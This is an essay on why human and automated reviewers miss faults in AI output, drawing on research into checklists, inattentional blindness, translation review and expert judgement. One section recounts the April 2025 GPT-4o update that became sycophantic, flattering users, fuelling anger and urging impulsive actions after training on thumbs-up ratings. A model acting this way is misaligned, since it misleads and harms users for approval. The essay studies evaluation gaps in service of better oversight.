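The missing warning is harder to test in this way. If the researchers ask whether the letter warned the patient about her flu powder, a reviewer who remembers no warning will correctly say no, even if she never thought about the powder. It would be better to ask which the patient said she was taking, a flu powder or a cough syrup. A correct answer would suggest that the reviewer had noticed the powder, but not that she had connected it with the tablets.

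Researchers could ask each reviewer about the flattery only once, because once asked, she would probably watch for it in later letters. They would therefore need many reviewers, especially if the effect is small. If 75% choose correctly, as in the invented example, 60 people are enough to show that they weren't all guessing. To reliably detect a rate like the 54.5% for shape in Experiment 5, researchers would need about 1,000 reviewers who had left the flattery out of their reports.

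## What checklists add and what they leave out

If the clinic wants to know whether its reviewers notice flattery, it can ask on the form, "Does the letter praise the patient's judgement?" A reviewer who noticed the praise but would not have mentioned it now has to answer. A checklist can bring out observations that a general question doesn't, as symptom lists do in drug trials.

When she reads the question, the reviewer may go back to a sentence she skimmed. She may also tick a box for a suspicion she would have considered too weak to write up unprompted. But like the viewers who were counting passes, she has less attention for everything else, in this case the parts of the letter that the questions don't cover. If the form has no space for comments, she also can't report a fault that isn't on the list. We should therefore expect reviewers with a checklist to report some faults more often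 and others less often, and a fair test has to count both effects.

### Faults on the list and faults off it

Suppose a batch of letters contains 20 faults. The clinic's checklist covers twelve of them, such as wrong doses and missing warnings. It doesn't cover the other eight, such as flattery or advice meant for a different patient. One group of reviewers writes open reports and another uses the checklist.

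| | Listed kinds (12 faults) | Other kinds (8 faults) | All 20 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open report | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Checklist | 9 | 1 | 10 |

Reviewers with the checklist and reviewers without it each report 10 faults. A clinic that scores only the listed kinds will conclude that the checklist won 9 to 6, and it won't see that reports of other kinds fell from 4 to 1. This mistake is easy to make because whoever draws up the list probably believes that it covers the faults that matter, and will plant faults of the same kinds to test it. Having a pharmacist fill in the same form to establish the right answers doesn't help, because the form doesn't prompt the pharmacist to write about flattery either.

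Even if the two methods tie at 10, one may be better than the other. Patients are safer if the checklist catches three more overdoses but misses three compliments, but not if it catches three more spelling mistakes and misses three letters containing another patient's advice.

The totals also don't show why the unlisted faults went unreported. To find out, the clinic could give a third group the same checklist with an empty box at the end. If that group reports 4 of the 8 unlisted faults, the reviewers had been noticing them but had nowhere to report them. If it still reports only 1, the box isn't enough, perhaps because the questions take up the reviewers' attention or lead them to think that nothing else is their job.

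### Checklists in software inspection

Software engineers also pay people to search documents for faults, so they have long compared checklists with unguided reading. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), Akinola and Osofisan had students inspect code over a computer network. Students without a checklist found about 43% of the defects, and those with one found about 35%. The difference was not statistically significant, nor were the differences in effort and false alarms.

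Akinola and Osofisan cite a similar result by Lanubile and Visaggio, who found no difference when teams inspected documents describing what a program should do. Akinola and Osofisan also cite an experiment in which reviewers of design documents either used a checklist or read from an assigned perspective. Reviewers found 70% of the defects with the checklist and 69% with the assigned perspective, but the checklist took longer.

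*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) describes a more favourable result from a study by Oladele and Adedayo, in which undergraduates with a checklist found more defects than those without one and raised half as many false alarms. If a checklist mainly lowered the reporting threshold, we would expect more false alarms. Perhaps a list also shows inexperienced reviewers what doesn't count as a defect, so they stop reporting it.

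When a study reports a single percentage for all defects, a tie could mean that the checklist changed nothing or that it led reviewers to find some defects instead of others, as it did for the hypothetical reviewers who reported 10 faults each. Only separate counts for listed and unlisted defects would show which happened.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

Braz and colleagues tested whether a checklist does more than a simple instruction. They asked 150 people, most of them working software engineers, to review 160 lines of code with two planted vulnerabilities. The code wrote users' unencrypted passwords to a log file whenever a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can break quickly. Every reviewer was asked to take the task seriously. Some also learned that the researchers were interested in security, and some of these had to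 work through a checklist as well.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged passwords | Found the weak method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

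Reviewers found 54% of the vulnerabilities they could have found when their instructions mentioned security, and 12% when they didn't. The first share is about four and a half times the second. The paper's statement that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability refers to a ratio of odds. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes a similar result from an earlier experiment by Braz and other colleagues, in which many developers who had missed a common vulnerability found it once they learned that the code contained one.

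The researchers detected no benefit from the checklists, although both included questions about the two planted vulnerabilities. But the groups were small, and the results for the logged passwords are compatible with the shorter checklist raising or lowering detection by as much as 20 percentage points. More than two thirds of the people who opened the online experiment never finished it, so those who did may have been unusually conscientious, whether or not they had a checklist.

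The reviewers' explanations show where a checklist can and can't help. One had overlooked what the code was writing to the log, saw the item on the list and went back to check. Another didn't know that MD5 was so weak and judged it a good choice. A list can direct this second reviewer to the right line, but she will still misjudge it. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 said it had helped, and ten said they could have found the vulnerabilities without it. A few admitted to ignoring the list or reading it only after the review.

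Braz and colleagues conclude that a simple instruction may be better than a complicated list. That is reasonable advice for finding security problems, but the experiment couldn't measure whether concentrating on security makes reviewers miss other faults, because the researchers had removed every other fault they knew of from the code. One uninstructed reviewer said they had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". In real code, that reviewer might have caught problems that the security-minded ones missed. The scoring also covered only the two vulnerabilities, so we don't know how many sound lines the instructed reviewers flagged, or how much of the gain came from a lower threshold for flagging code rather than a better ability to tell vulnerable code from sound code.

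### Checklists for judging AI text

There is less evidence about people who review AI text with a checklist. *Rethinking Scientific Summarization Evaluation* (2024) compared the scores people gave to summaries of scientific papers when they rated them as a whole and when they rated them one facet at a time. The facet-by-facet scores were steadier, with the middle half of the resampled scores spanning 0.26 instead of 0.40. Both methods ranked the summarization systems in the same order. Steadier scores are useful, but they don't show that reviewers missed less. If ten members of staff answer the same four questions about the clinic's letter, they may agree closely and still all leave out the flattery if none of the questions covers it.

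Researchers have paid more attention to automatic judges, which are language models that grade other models' outputs. In 2024, Cook and colleagues had a model write a separate list of yes/no questions for each request. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cook and colleagues found these lists brought automatic judgements closer to human ones.

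Furuhashi and colleagues found the benefit less dependable. They tested eight models as judges with six ways of generating checklists. Each model judged every case ten times without a checklist, and the researchers then tried adding one only where the ten verdicts were inconsistent. This selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type when the judges picked the better of two replies, but in none when they scored a single reply from 1 to 5. Using no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges when comparing replies, but no type of checklist was consistently the best.

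The researchers also compared 158 model-written questions with 116 that people had written for the same requests. About 58% of the human questions had an equivalent on the generated lists, and about 66% of the generated questions had an equivalent on the human ones. Both kinds of list therefore left out many questions that the other included. Questions that only people had written tended to be about the format of the reply, while those that only the model had written often raised considerations that the request didn't state.

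Agreement with human scores is a poor test of whether a checklist catches what people miss, because a question that draws attention to a fault the human raters overlooked will lower that agreement. Furuhashi and colleagues took checklists that had moved a judge's scores away from the human ones and removed their questions one at a time. Removing a question brought the scores closer to the human ones in about 40% of cases, though usually only slightly. But when the researchers read a sample of these questions, they considered over 85% of them usable, and many matched questions that people had written themselves. The human scores were also not very consistent, with correlations between the expert raters of 0.35 for the easier requests and 0.52 for the harder ones.

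Who writes a checklist also affects how well automatic judges perform. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on such lists, cites a test on 1,147 difficult pairs of replies, where judges were on average 27% more accurate with human-written criteria than with model-written ones. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), adding short, concrete examples to human-written criteria improved agreement between automatic and human judges, but having a model rewrite the criteria at greater length reduced agreement by 15–20%.

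A judge may also barely consider the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 health conversations in which researchers kept each reply the same but reversed the criterion, so a reply that had passed should now fail. The automatic judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one set of replies and 32.2% for another. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been true opposites, although the researchers checked them by hand. People may do something similar, forming an overall impression of a letter and then ticking the boxes to match. The clinic could test this by asking half its reviewers whether a warning is present and the other half whether one is missing.

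*Rubricon* (2026) improves a list by finding its gaps. It has a model write replies meant to satisfy every current criterion, looks for defects in them without using the list, and turns those defects into new criteria. If the clinic's form asked only about dosage and warnings, a draft could satisfy it and still begin with a paragraph of praise, so the clinic would know to add a question about tone. But someone or something still has to notice the praise without being asked about it. *Rubricon* uses other model checks for this, so a fault the models don't recognise would stay off the list.

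### Criteria that change as people read

Even a careful checklist writer can't list every fault in advance, because people often don't know what they object to until they see it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed this while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a model's outputs (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024). A developer chooses criteria, with suggestions from a model, and grades a sample of outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then selects the checks that best match those grades.

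Nine professionals tried EvalGen, mostly on a task in which a model had to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. EvalGen didn't allow this during grading, so they had to finish the process and start again. Until then, they were like a reviewer whose form has no box for a problem she has just noticed. Two participants chose to grade some outputs before picking any criteria, and one of them found rules that were missing from the model's original instructions. Another participant, who had not graded any outputs first, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting.

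The same five people also changed the meaning of criteria they already had. Two of them first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require it only of most entities. Another participant hadn't considered whether the model should be allowed to turn the hashtag #Nike into "Nike" until it did so in some outputs but not others. This participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

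Shankar and colleagues call these changes criteria drift and treat them mainly as a form of learning, which seems right for the hashtag. The change involving proper nouns is more worrying. The original rule may have been too strict for the purpose, or the participants may have got used to the model's mistakes. The study had no independent standard of a good output, so we can't tell which. Similarly, a clinic staff member who objects to flattery in the first draft might, after seeing it in the next thirty, decide that a little praise is acceptable and stop reporting it.

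Trying to be consistent can also lead evaluators to give grades they disagree with. One participant twice marked an output as bad to match earlier grades, without believing it was bad. Others went back and changed their earlier grades, which EvalGen allowed. A reviewer who can't reopen finished letters has to choose between applying a rule she no longer believes in and treating similar letters differently.

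Nine people in one session are too few to show how common such changes are, but later work confirms that they happen elsewhere. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked experts and ordinary users in nutrition and mathematics teaching to write criteria for AI replies, first from the request alone and again after reading a reply. Five language models did the same. The criteria changed between the two stages, and those from experts, users and models became more alike in the second stage because they concerned features explicitly present in the reply.

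This convergence makes omissions harder to catch. Someone who reads only the patient's message might write that the reply must mention the paracetamol in her flu powder. After reading the draft, the same person may think of criteria for the dose and the friendly opening, because the draft contains both. But reviewers are unlikely to write a criterion about flattery until they have seen some. They therefore have good reason to write some criteria before reading the draft and add others afterwards, though the later ones will probably lean towards what the model wrote.

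### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A fault that isn't on a company's list of tests can get through even when reviewers sense that something is wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such case, an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users talked to, noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

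The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour, carried out safety evaluations, had its own experts talk to the model, and tried it on a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version, but some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the deployment evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers'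 impressions alone. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

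The testers reported their unease, and the people making the decision knew about it but gave more weight to other evidence. OpenAI says, however, that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing", because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The testers may have noticed the flattery and thought of it as a matter of tone, sensed a change they couldn't name, or disliked something else.

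Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) go further in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy. If the article is right that this happened before the launch, at least some of the testers had already recognised and named the fault. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since people can discuss a problem in a chat channel without entering it as a finding in a test report.

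A question about sycophancy on the testers' form might have turned "slightly off" into a definite finding, which would have been harder to set aside. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests that a new version went through before deployment checked for it.

The favourable user data were also weaker evidence than they may have seemed. The trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between replies, and OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on thumbs-up ratings. If people like being flattered, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in such a trial. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the user trial over the testers. That seems fair in hindsight, though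 experienced testers presumably also have misgivings about updates that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI doesn't say how often this happens.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence came from indirect measurements or testers' impressions. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had said it would revise how it used feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

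OpenAI now appears to measure sycophancy. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o and that, by the company's own figure, its successor GPT-5 cut sycophantic replies by more than two thirds. But everyone at the company now knows about sycophancy, and it is harder to tell from outside whether a tester's vague unease about an unlisted fault would now stop a launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Anyone deciding on a launch would still have had to weigh a tester's feeling that something was slightly off against goals like that.

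## How expert and lay reviewers differ in what they leave out

An expert hired to check a clinic's letters could have at least three kinds of expertise. The first is knowledge of the subject. A pharmacist, for example, knows that 6 grams of paracetamol a day is too much. The second is training in a review method. Someone who has learned to compare every line of a draft with the patient's message may ask about the flu powder without knowing what is in it. The third is experience with AI text. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might recognise the opening compliment as typical of such systems.

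A reviewer can have subject knowledge, training in a review method, or experience with chatbots without having the other two. Someone trained only in the method has no reason to question a dose that looks consistent, and a chatbot user may know nothing about the drugs. A pharmacist may find the medical errors but leave out the flattery because she regards tone as somebody else's job. Researchers rarely test the three separately. Professional translators, for example, know both languages and have usually practised checking translations, so if they find more errors than crowdworkers do, the knowledge or the practice could be the reason.

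### Knowledge of the subject

Translation is convenient for studying the effect of subject knowledge, because reviewers who don't understand the original can spot only some of the errors. Researchers distinguish fluency errors, where the wording is clumsy or ungrammatical, from adequacy errors, where the meaning is wrong even though the sentence may read perfectly well.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find a lost item. They read four of her messages in Spanish with English translations, rated each translation as correct, unclear or problematic, and chose which of two pictures matched the message. The second and third translations contained errors. In one message, the woman had looked at a string instrument, which the translation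 called a "bristle instrument". In the other, she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation began with "Write", which pointed to the wrong picture.

Each visitor saw one of three kinds of error. The 36 who knew Spanish well noticed the errors, whichever kind they saw. The 353 who knew some Spanish noticed the clumsy English but not the wrong meanings. The 63 who knew none did not reliably notice either, although people who spoke only English had recognised the clumsy sentences when the researchers tested them beforehand. Perhaps the visitors who knew no Spanish assumed that the odd English reflected something in the Spanish original, which they could see but couldn't read. Their group was also small, with about 21 people per kind of error, so the researchers could easily have missed a weak effect. The fluent group was even smaller and still showed an advantage,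 so that advantage was probably large.

According to Xiao and colleagues, visitors who didn't know Spanish often relied on a translation because they couldn't assess it, not because they thought it was right. A lay reviewer who passes the paracetamol dose may also be unable to judge it, and a form with space only for faults gives her nowhere to record that.

Lay readers seem to react most to the errors they can see. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), a pilot study of trust in machine translation, found that users responded more strongly to fluency errors than to adequacy errors. We should therefore expect lay reports to contain too many complaints about wording relative to meaning.

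*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) collected the errors that people named in a model's answers to questions about scholarly papers. A developer mainly checked whether the model had extracted the right information and coped with different formats. Researchers who knew the fields looked at scholarly quality and consistency, and found answers that misunderstood basic scientific principles or conflated technical concepts. Five of these researchers worried that plausible but wrong statements would mislead non-experts. The study didn't measure this effect on lay readers, but the prediction fits the museum results.

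Reviewers who know a subject don't always use that knowledge. Most of the 20 physicians who checked AI-drafted replies to patients approved the one that missed a child's ketoacidosis, although the child had typical signs of it.

### Translators, bilinguals and crowdworkers

The largest early comparison of expert and lay reviewers also comes from translation. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used news texts from WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. Each text had ten translations, two or three by people and the rest by machines. Crowdworkers and professional translators scored the same translations on the same scale from 0 to 6.

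The crowdworkers barely distinguished between the translations. For English to German, their average scores for the ten versions lay between 4.85 and 5.31, while the professionals' averages ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. For Chinese to English, the crowdworkers scored a machine translation highest, ahead of both human translations, while the professionals put both human translations first. The crowdworkers must have overlooked many of the faults or thought they hardly mattered, because raters who were only lenient would still give the worse translation a lower score. Some may also have clicked "5" without reading, which would bring the averages closer together, so we can't attribute the whole difference to lack of knowledge.

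The crowdworkers also seem to have penalised things that weren't faults. Linguists wrote one of the German versions as a deliberately free paraphrase. The professionals ranked it above every machine translation, but the crowdworkers ranked it fifth, behind two machine translations. Freitag and colleagues take this as support for the idea that crowdworkers prefer literal translations because such translations are easier to check. A reviewer who compares word by word will see a mismatch wherever the translator has rephrased something well.

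In more recent work, the gap between professionals and others is smaller, at least when the others are well chosen. For *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three professional linguists mark errors in each of 600 machine translations from English into Russian. Assessors who were native Russian speakers with advanced English but no training in translation did the same, following the same instructions. The researchers also had the marks that annotators had made for WMT under a simpler procedure. They used two linguists' marks as the reference and scored everyone else's against it, including the third linguist's.

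| Who marked the errors | Share of reference errors found | Share of major errors found | Share of own marks that match the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third linguist | 46.8% | 65.3% | 44.3% |
| Assessors who saw two translations together | 39.3% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| Assessors who saw one translation at a time | 31.8% | 49.8% | 46.4% |
| WMT annotators | 12.3% | 26.6% | 61.9% |

The most surprising result is in the top row, where a professional linguist marked less than half of the errors another professional had marked in the same text, and about two thirds of the major ones. So for a large part of what the assessors left out, more training would not reliably have helped.

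Assessors who saw two translations together found 7.5 percentage points more of the reference errors than assessors who saw one at a time. Linguists who also saw two found another 7.5 points more. If the two sets of assessors were comparable, seeing a second translation helped them about as much as being a linguist would have, presumably because it drew attention to places where the translations differed. For major errors, expertise made a larger difference (9.6 points) than the second translation (5.9 points).

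The WMT annotators left out far more than anyone else, but their marks were the most likely to match the reference. Judging from the figures, they marked only about a fifth as many passages as the linguists did. This is what one expects from people with a high threshold for reporting errors. They may have seen many of the other errors and thought them too small to mark, and the simpler procedure may have encouraged this.

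The number of errors marked varies just as widely elsewhere. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), which introduced that simpler procedure, experienced annotators marked 0.45 errors per segment of text, and a second group, of translators, marked more than twice as many. When the researchers had their own annotators repeat the more detailed procedure of an earlier WMT campaign, they recorded a seventh as many errors per segment as the campaign had. They attributed the difference mainly to who did the marking. But a longer list isn't necessarily more complete, because some annotators mark every slightly awkward phrase.

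Experts also differ from one another in the kinds of fault they leave out. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, six professionals shared the detailed marking of the German translations. One recorded fewer accuracy errors than any of the others but marked awkward style more often, while another hardly marked awkward style at all. The strictest rater gave almost twice as many penalty points for accuracy as the mildest. They read partly different documents, which may explain some of this, but a review by one expert, such as a clinic's only pharmacist, still reflects that person's habits as well as their knowledge.

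### Training in the method

The effect of reviewing practice alone is harder to judge, because people who have it usually know the subject too. Freitag and colleagues' results for the free German paraphrase offer a hint. One group of professionals gave each passage a single score and placed the paraphrase closer to the best machine translation than to the ordinary human translation ranked just above it. A separate group of professionals had to highlight every error and name its type and severity, and they placed the paraphrase closer to the human translation. Both groups knew German, so the method probably made the difference. Freitag and colleagues suggest that raters who have to point to an error are less likely to mark a translation down just because it isn't literal.

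In that case the method prevented false alarms. It could also prevent misses if it makes the reviewer check something she would otherwise have skipped, but she would still need to know the maximum dose to notice that a stated dose exceeds it. A method can also limit how many errors she reports. The professionals in that study could mark at most five errors per segment, so when they found more, they had to choose the five worst and leave out the rest.

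Screening people for skill in the method does not replace either kind of knowledge. Kasner and colleagues concluded that crowdworkers' error marks varied in quality even though all the workers had passed a qualifying task.

### Experience with AI text

People who use language models a lot can become very good at recognising AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked annotators to decide which English non-fiction articles were by journalists and which were by a model, with half from each. Of the first five annotators, four rarely or never used language models for writing. The fifth edited AI text every day and was almost always right. The researchers then recruited four more people like the fifth.

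On the first 60 articles, the five frequent users recognised 92.7% of the AI articles on average and mistook about 3% of the human ones for AI. The other four reviewers recognised 56.7% of the AI articles and mistook just over half of the human ones. Sensitivity (d′) was about 3.3 for the frequent users and about 0.1 for the others, yet the others rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5, not far below the frequent users' 4.39. The frequent users then judged 300 articles, including some that a model had paraphrased or tried to make sound more human. Their majority vote misclassified only one, an AI article, as human.

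Some of the five annotators made many mistakes individually, but the vote hides this because the others outvoted them. One recognized only 5 of 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, then a new model, as AI-written, and none of another 30 that o1-pro had written to sound human. This annotator had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. Another mistook 30% of the human articles for AI in the round that used Anthropic's Claude, after relying heavily on a list of words that ChatGPT overuses.

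Russell and colleagues also asked for written explanations. The frequent users most often named vocabulary, such as "vibrant", "crucial" and "testament". They also named a lack of originality and formulaic sentences and structures, including vaguely optimistic endings. When judging o1-pro's text, they paid more attention to signs of a human author, such as journalists repeating "says" where a model varies it with "notes" and "explains". The less experienced annotators looked at some of the same features but drew the wrong conclusions. They took any unusual word or neutral prose as a sign of AI, and they expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than models, though people make more.

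Being widely read doesn't seem to teach people to recognize AI text. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, had 15 avid fiction readers compare long excerpts from published translations of novels with AI translations of the same passages. The readers correctly identified the AI version in 17 of 30 cases, about what guessing would give. Some relied on supposed signs of AI such as dashes, or assumed that an AI wouldn't swear. The task may also have been harder than in the other study, because the models were newer and were translating a novelist's work instead of writing their own.

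Recognising who wrote a text is a different task from finding its faults. The signs of AI authorship run all through an article, so a reader can skim half of it and still be right, but the wrong dose in the clinic's letter is in one sentence. Signs such as the word "crucial" are also unrelated to accuracy, so a letter can specify an overdose without containing any of them. The annotators answered one question about every article, and half of the articles were by AI, whereas a reviewer usually doesn't know what kind of fault to look for or whether there is one. Russell and colleagues chose their articles partly because judging them took no specialised knowledge. The clinic's staff already know that an AI drafted the letter, so they don't need to work out who wrote it.

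The two tasks overlap when a model's habit is itself a fault. A vaguely optimistic ending, for example, gives a patient no information. It is plausible that a person who has read hundreds of flattering chatbot replies would be quicker to report the praise in the letter, but the study didn't ask anyone to look for faults. Familiarity could also make people less likely to report them. When Greek teachers corrected suggested marks, those who felt confident with technology were among those who seemed to defer most to marks they believed came from an AI.

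### Experience and unexpected findings

If experts need less effort for their main task, they should have more attention left for other things. Drew, Võ and Wolfe's radiologists were slightly better than people without medical training at noticing a gorilla in a chest scan. Four of the 24 radiologists noticed it, and none of the 25 untrained observers did. With groups that small, the difference could just about be due to chance.

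*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) tested radiologists with abnormalities relevant to their work rather than a gorilla. Fifty radiologists marked lung nodules in a series of chest scans. The last scan also contained enlarged lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across, about 30 times the size of the smallest nodules. Afterwards, 33 of the 50 (66%) said they had seen no sign of breast cancer, and 15 (30%) reported no enlarged lymph nodes. Half were still in training and others had decades of practice, but those who missed the mass had about as many years of experience as those who reported it, and specialists in chest imaging did no better than the rest.

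The task made far more difference. Thirty other radiologists looked at the same scan with a list of possible abnormalities and ticked the ones they saw. Only one missed the mass, and three missed the lymph nodes. Williams and colleagues describe this as searching for a broader range of abnormalities, but the list named a breast mass, so it also prompted the radiologists to look for one. The result therefore doesn't show what they would have found if they had only been told to report anything abnormal.

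Williams and colleagues compared radiologists with other radiologists, so their results don't show whether lay people would have done worse. Ekelund and colleagues compared experts with novices in a meta-analysis of 14 samples with 1,153 people. They found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected object. The odds of noticing it were 1.33 times as high for experts, but the confidence interval runs from 0.78 to 2.28, so expertise might help, do nothing or do slight harm. Whether the object was relevant to the experts' work made no notable difference.

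Results vary widely across the samples behind that average. Fifty of 75 experienced police officers noticed a pistol on the dashboard during a simulated traffic stop, compared with 42 of 100 trainees. But when anaesthesiologists and medical students watched a simulated operation for abnormalities, 10 of 31 anaesthesiologists noticed things such as the patient moving his head, compared with 28 of 46 students. In a simulation with a deteriorating patient, nurses with less than two years on a ward noticed more of the critical cues than those with more experience. From such results, Ekelund and colleagues calculate that the odds ratio in a new study could plausibly lie between 0.26 and 6.76.

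Expert knowledge may sometimes cause people to miss things that novices notice. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) asked 40 professional fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of prints matched. The last pair contained an image of a gorilla. For half of each group, the gorilla was small and sat in a smudged area at the edge, and 6 of 20 analysts and 4 of 20 novices noticed it. For the others, it covered most of the print and looked like ridges thickened by pressure. Only 2 of 20 analysts noticed this larger gorilla, compared with 9 of 20 novices, even though the analysts spent about twice as long on the pair and were much better at matching prints (93% correct overall, against 69%).

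Fingerprint analysts learn to ignore differences in pressure, because the same finger presses harder on some surfaces than on others. Robson and Tangen therefore regard missing the gorilla as a product of skill. Their result isn't very secure, because the analysts were on average twice as old as the novices, and the difference was significant only when the researchers included people who mentioned the gorilla in answer to a follow-up question as well as those who brought it up during the comparison. An experienced member of the clinic's staff might similarly overlook the flattery, because she has learned to skip the pleasantries in a letter, which never contain anything medically important.

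These tests all used images, films or simulations, but Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test with text in *Don't blink*. They gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports and 12 minutes to describe the abnormalities and suggest what to do next. One report contained a sentence that didn't belong. About half of the physicians saw a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 75% of them reported it. The others saw a normal finding from an eye examination in the middle of a description of the spine, and only 22% of them reported it.

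Fully trained physicians reported the stray sentence more often than residents, who are still in specialist training (61% of 28 compared with 43% of 60), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The study is too small to rule out a sizeable advantage for experience. It also can't distinguish physicians who missed the sentence from those who noticed it but didn't report it. Participants were asked about abnormalities, and normal pupils aren't one, so a physician could have seen the sentence, taken it for a clerical error and not reported it. Either explanation is a problem for output review, because a clinic would want to know about a sentence from another patient's file, and the sentence was harder to catch when it sounded medical.

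*Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes a meta-analysis of 74 samples in which standard tests of cognitive ability hardly predicted who would notice an unexpected object. Traits matter more when people know what they are searching for. Conscientiousness, for example, was related to how often airport baggage screeners missed their targets. A clinic might therefore be able to select staff who are good at finding wrong doses, but it has no known way to select staff who will notice problems nobody thought to ask about.

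### What lay readers notice

The patient is an expert only on how the letter reads to her. She may be confused by an instruction that a physician understands at once, or feel that the praise is a way of getting rid of her.

Literary readers can report a lot about how a translation reads, as the study by Ferstler and colleagues shows. Readers compared human and AI translations of short passages, highlighted good and poor wording, chose the version they preferred and gave reasons, without having to classify errors. They preferred the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons. They praised the human translations as natural and immersive, and one described an AI version as "translation for dummies". Their roughly 7,200 highlights showed that quality varied more within a single book in the AI translation than in the human one. All the automatic measures tested, including language models used as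 judges, scored the AI versions higher.

The preference was less certain when people read each excerpt of about 30 pages straight through. They chose the human version in 19 of 30 cases, nearly the same share, but with so few cases this could be chance. The readers also tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human, so some of their complaints may have come from a guess about the author. No professional translators reviewed the passages alongside them, so the study doesn't show that experts would have left out the same things.

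It isn't obvious who counts as an expert on tone. A patient who finds a reply cold hasn't missed anything just because a professor of communication finds it warm. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three of the researchers rated conversations as experts, using the same questions and scales as crowdworkers. One was a professor of communication who had led hundreds of workshops on empathy. The three gave 1,050 ratings each and mostly agreed, but their disagreements seemed reasonable enough that the researchers refused to treat expert ratings as the truth. Instead, they tested whether crowdworkers and models agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with one another.

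Reviewers' backgrounds also matter when a fault depends on what readers associate with a word or custom. An Indonesian reader may object to jasmine as a symbol of peace, but a foreign expert on language models has no reason to question it. Members of a particular group should likewise be better at spotting remarks that demean it, since they are more likely to have heard them before and to know how people use them. But reviewers who share a background don't always report the same faults. Annotators from the same country disagreed when they checked each other's findings.

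### Who writes the list of faults

Many comparisons of experts with lay people favor the experts, because experts also decide what counts as a fault. Suppose, for example, that a batch of letters contains 12 medical faults and 8 faults of tone or clarity. A typical pharmacist reports 9 of the medical faults and 2 of the others, while a typical patient reports 3 and 6. Faults of the same kind are equally easy for a given reviewer to find, and nobody raises a false alarm.

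| Reference list | Pharmacist's score | Patient's score |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 faults | 55% | 45% |
| The 11 faults reported by another pharmacist | 66% | 34% |
| The 9 faults reported by another patient | 42% | 58% |

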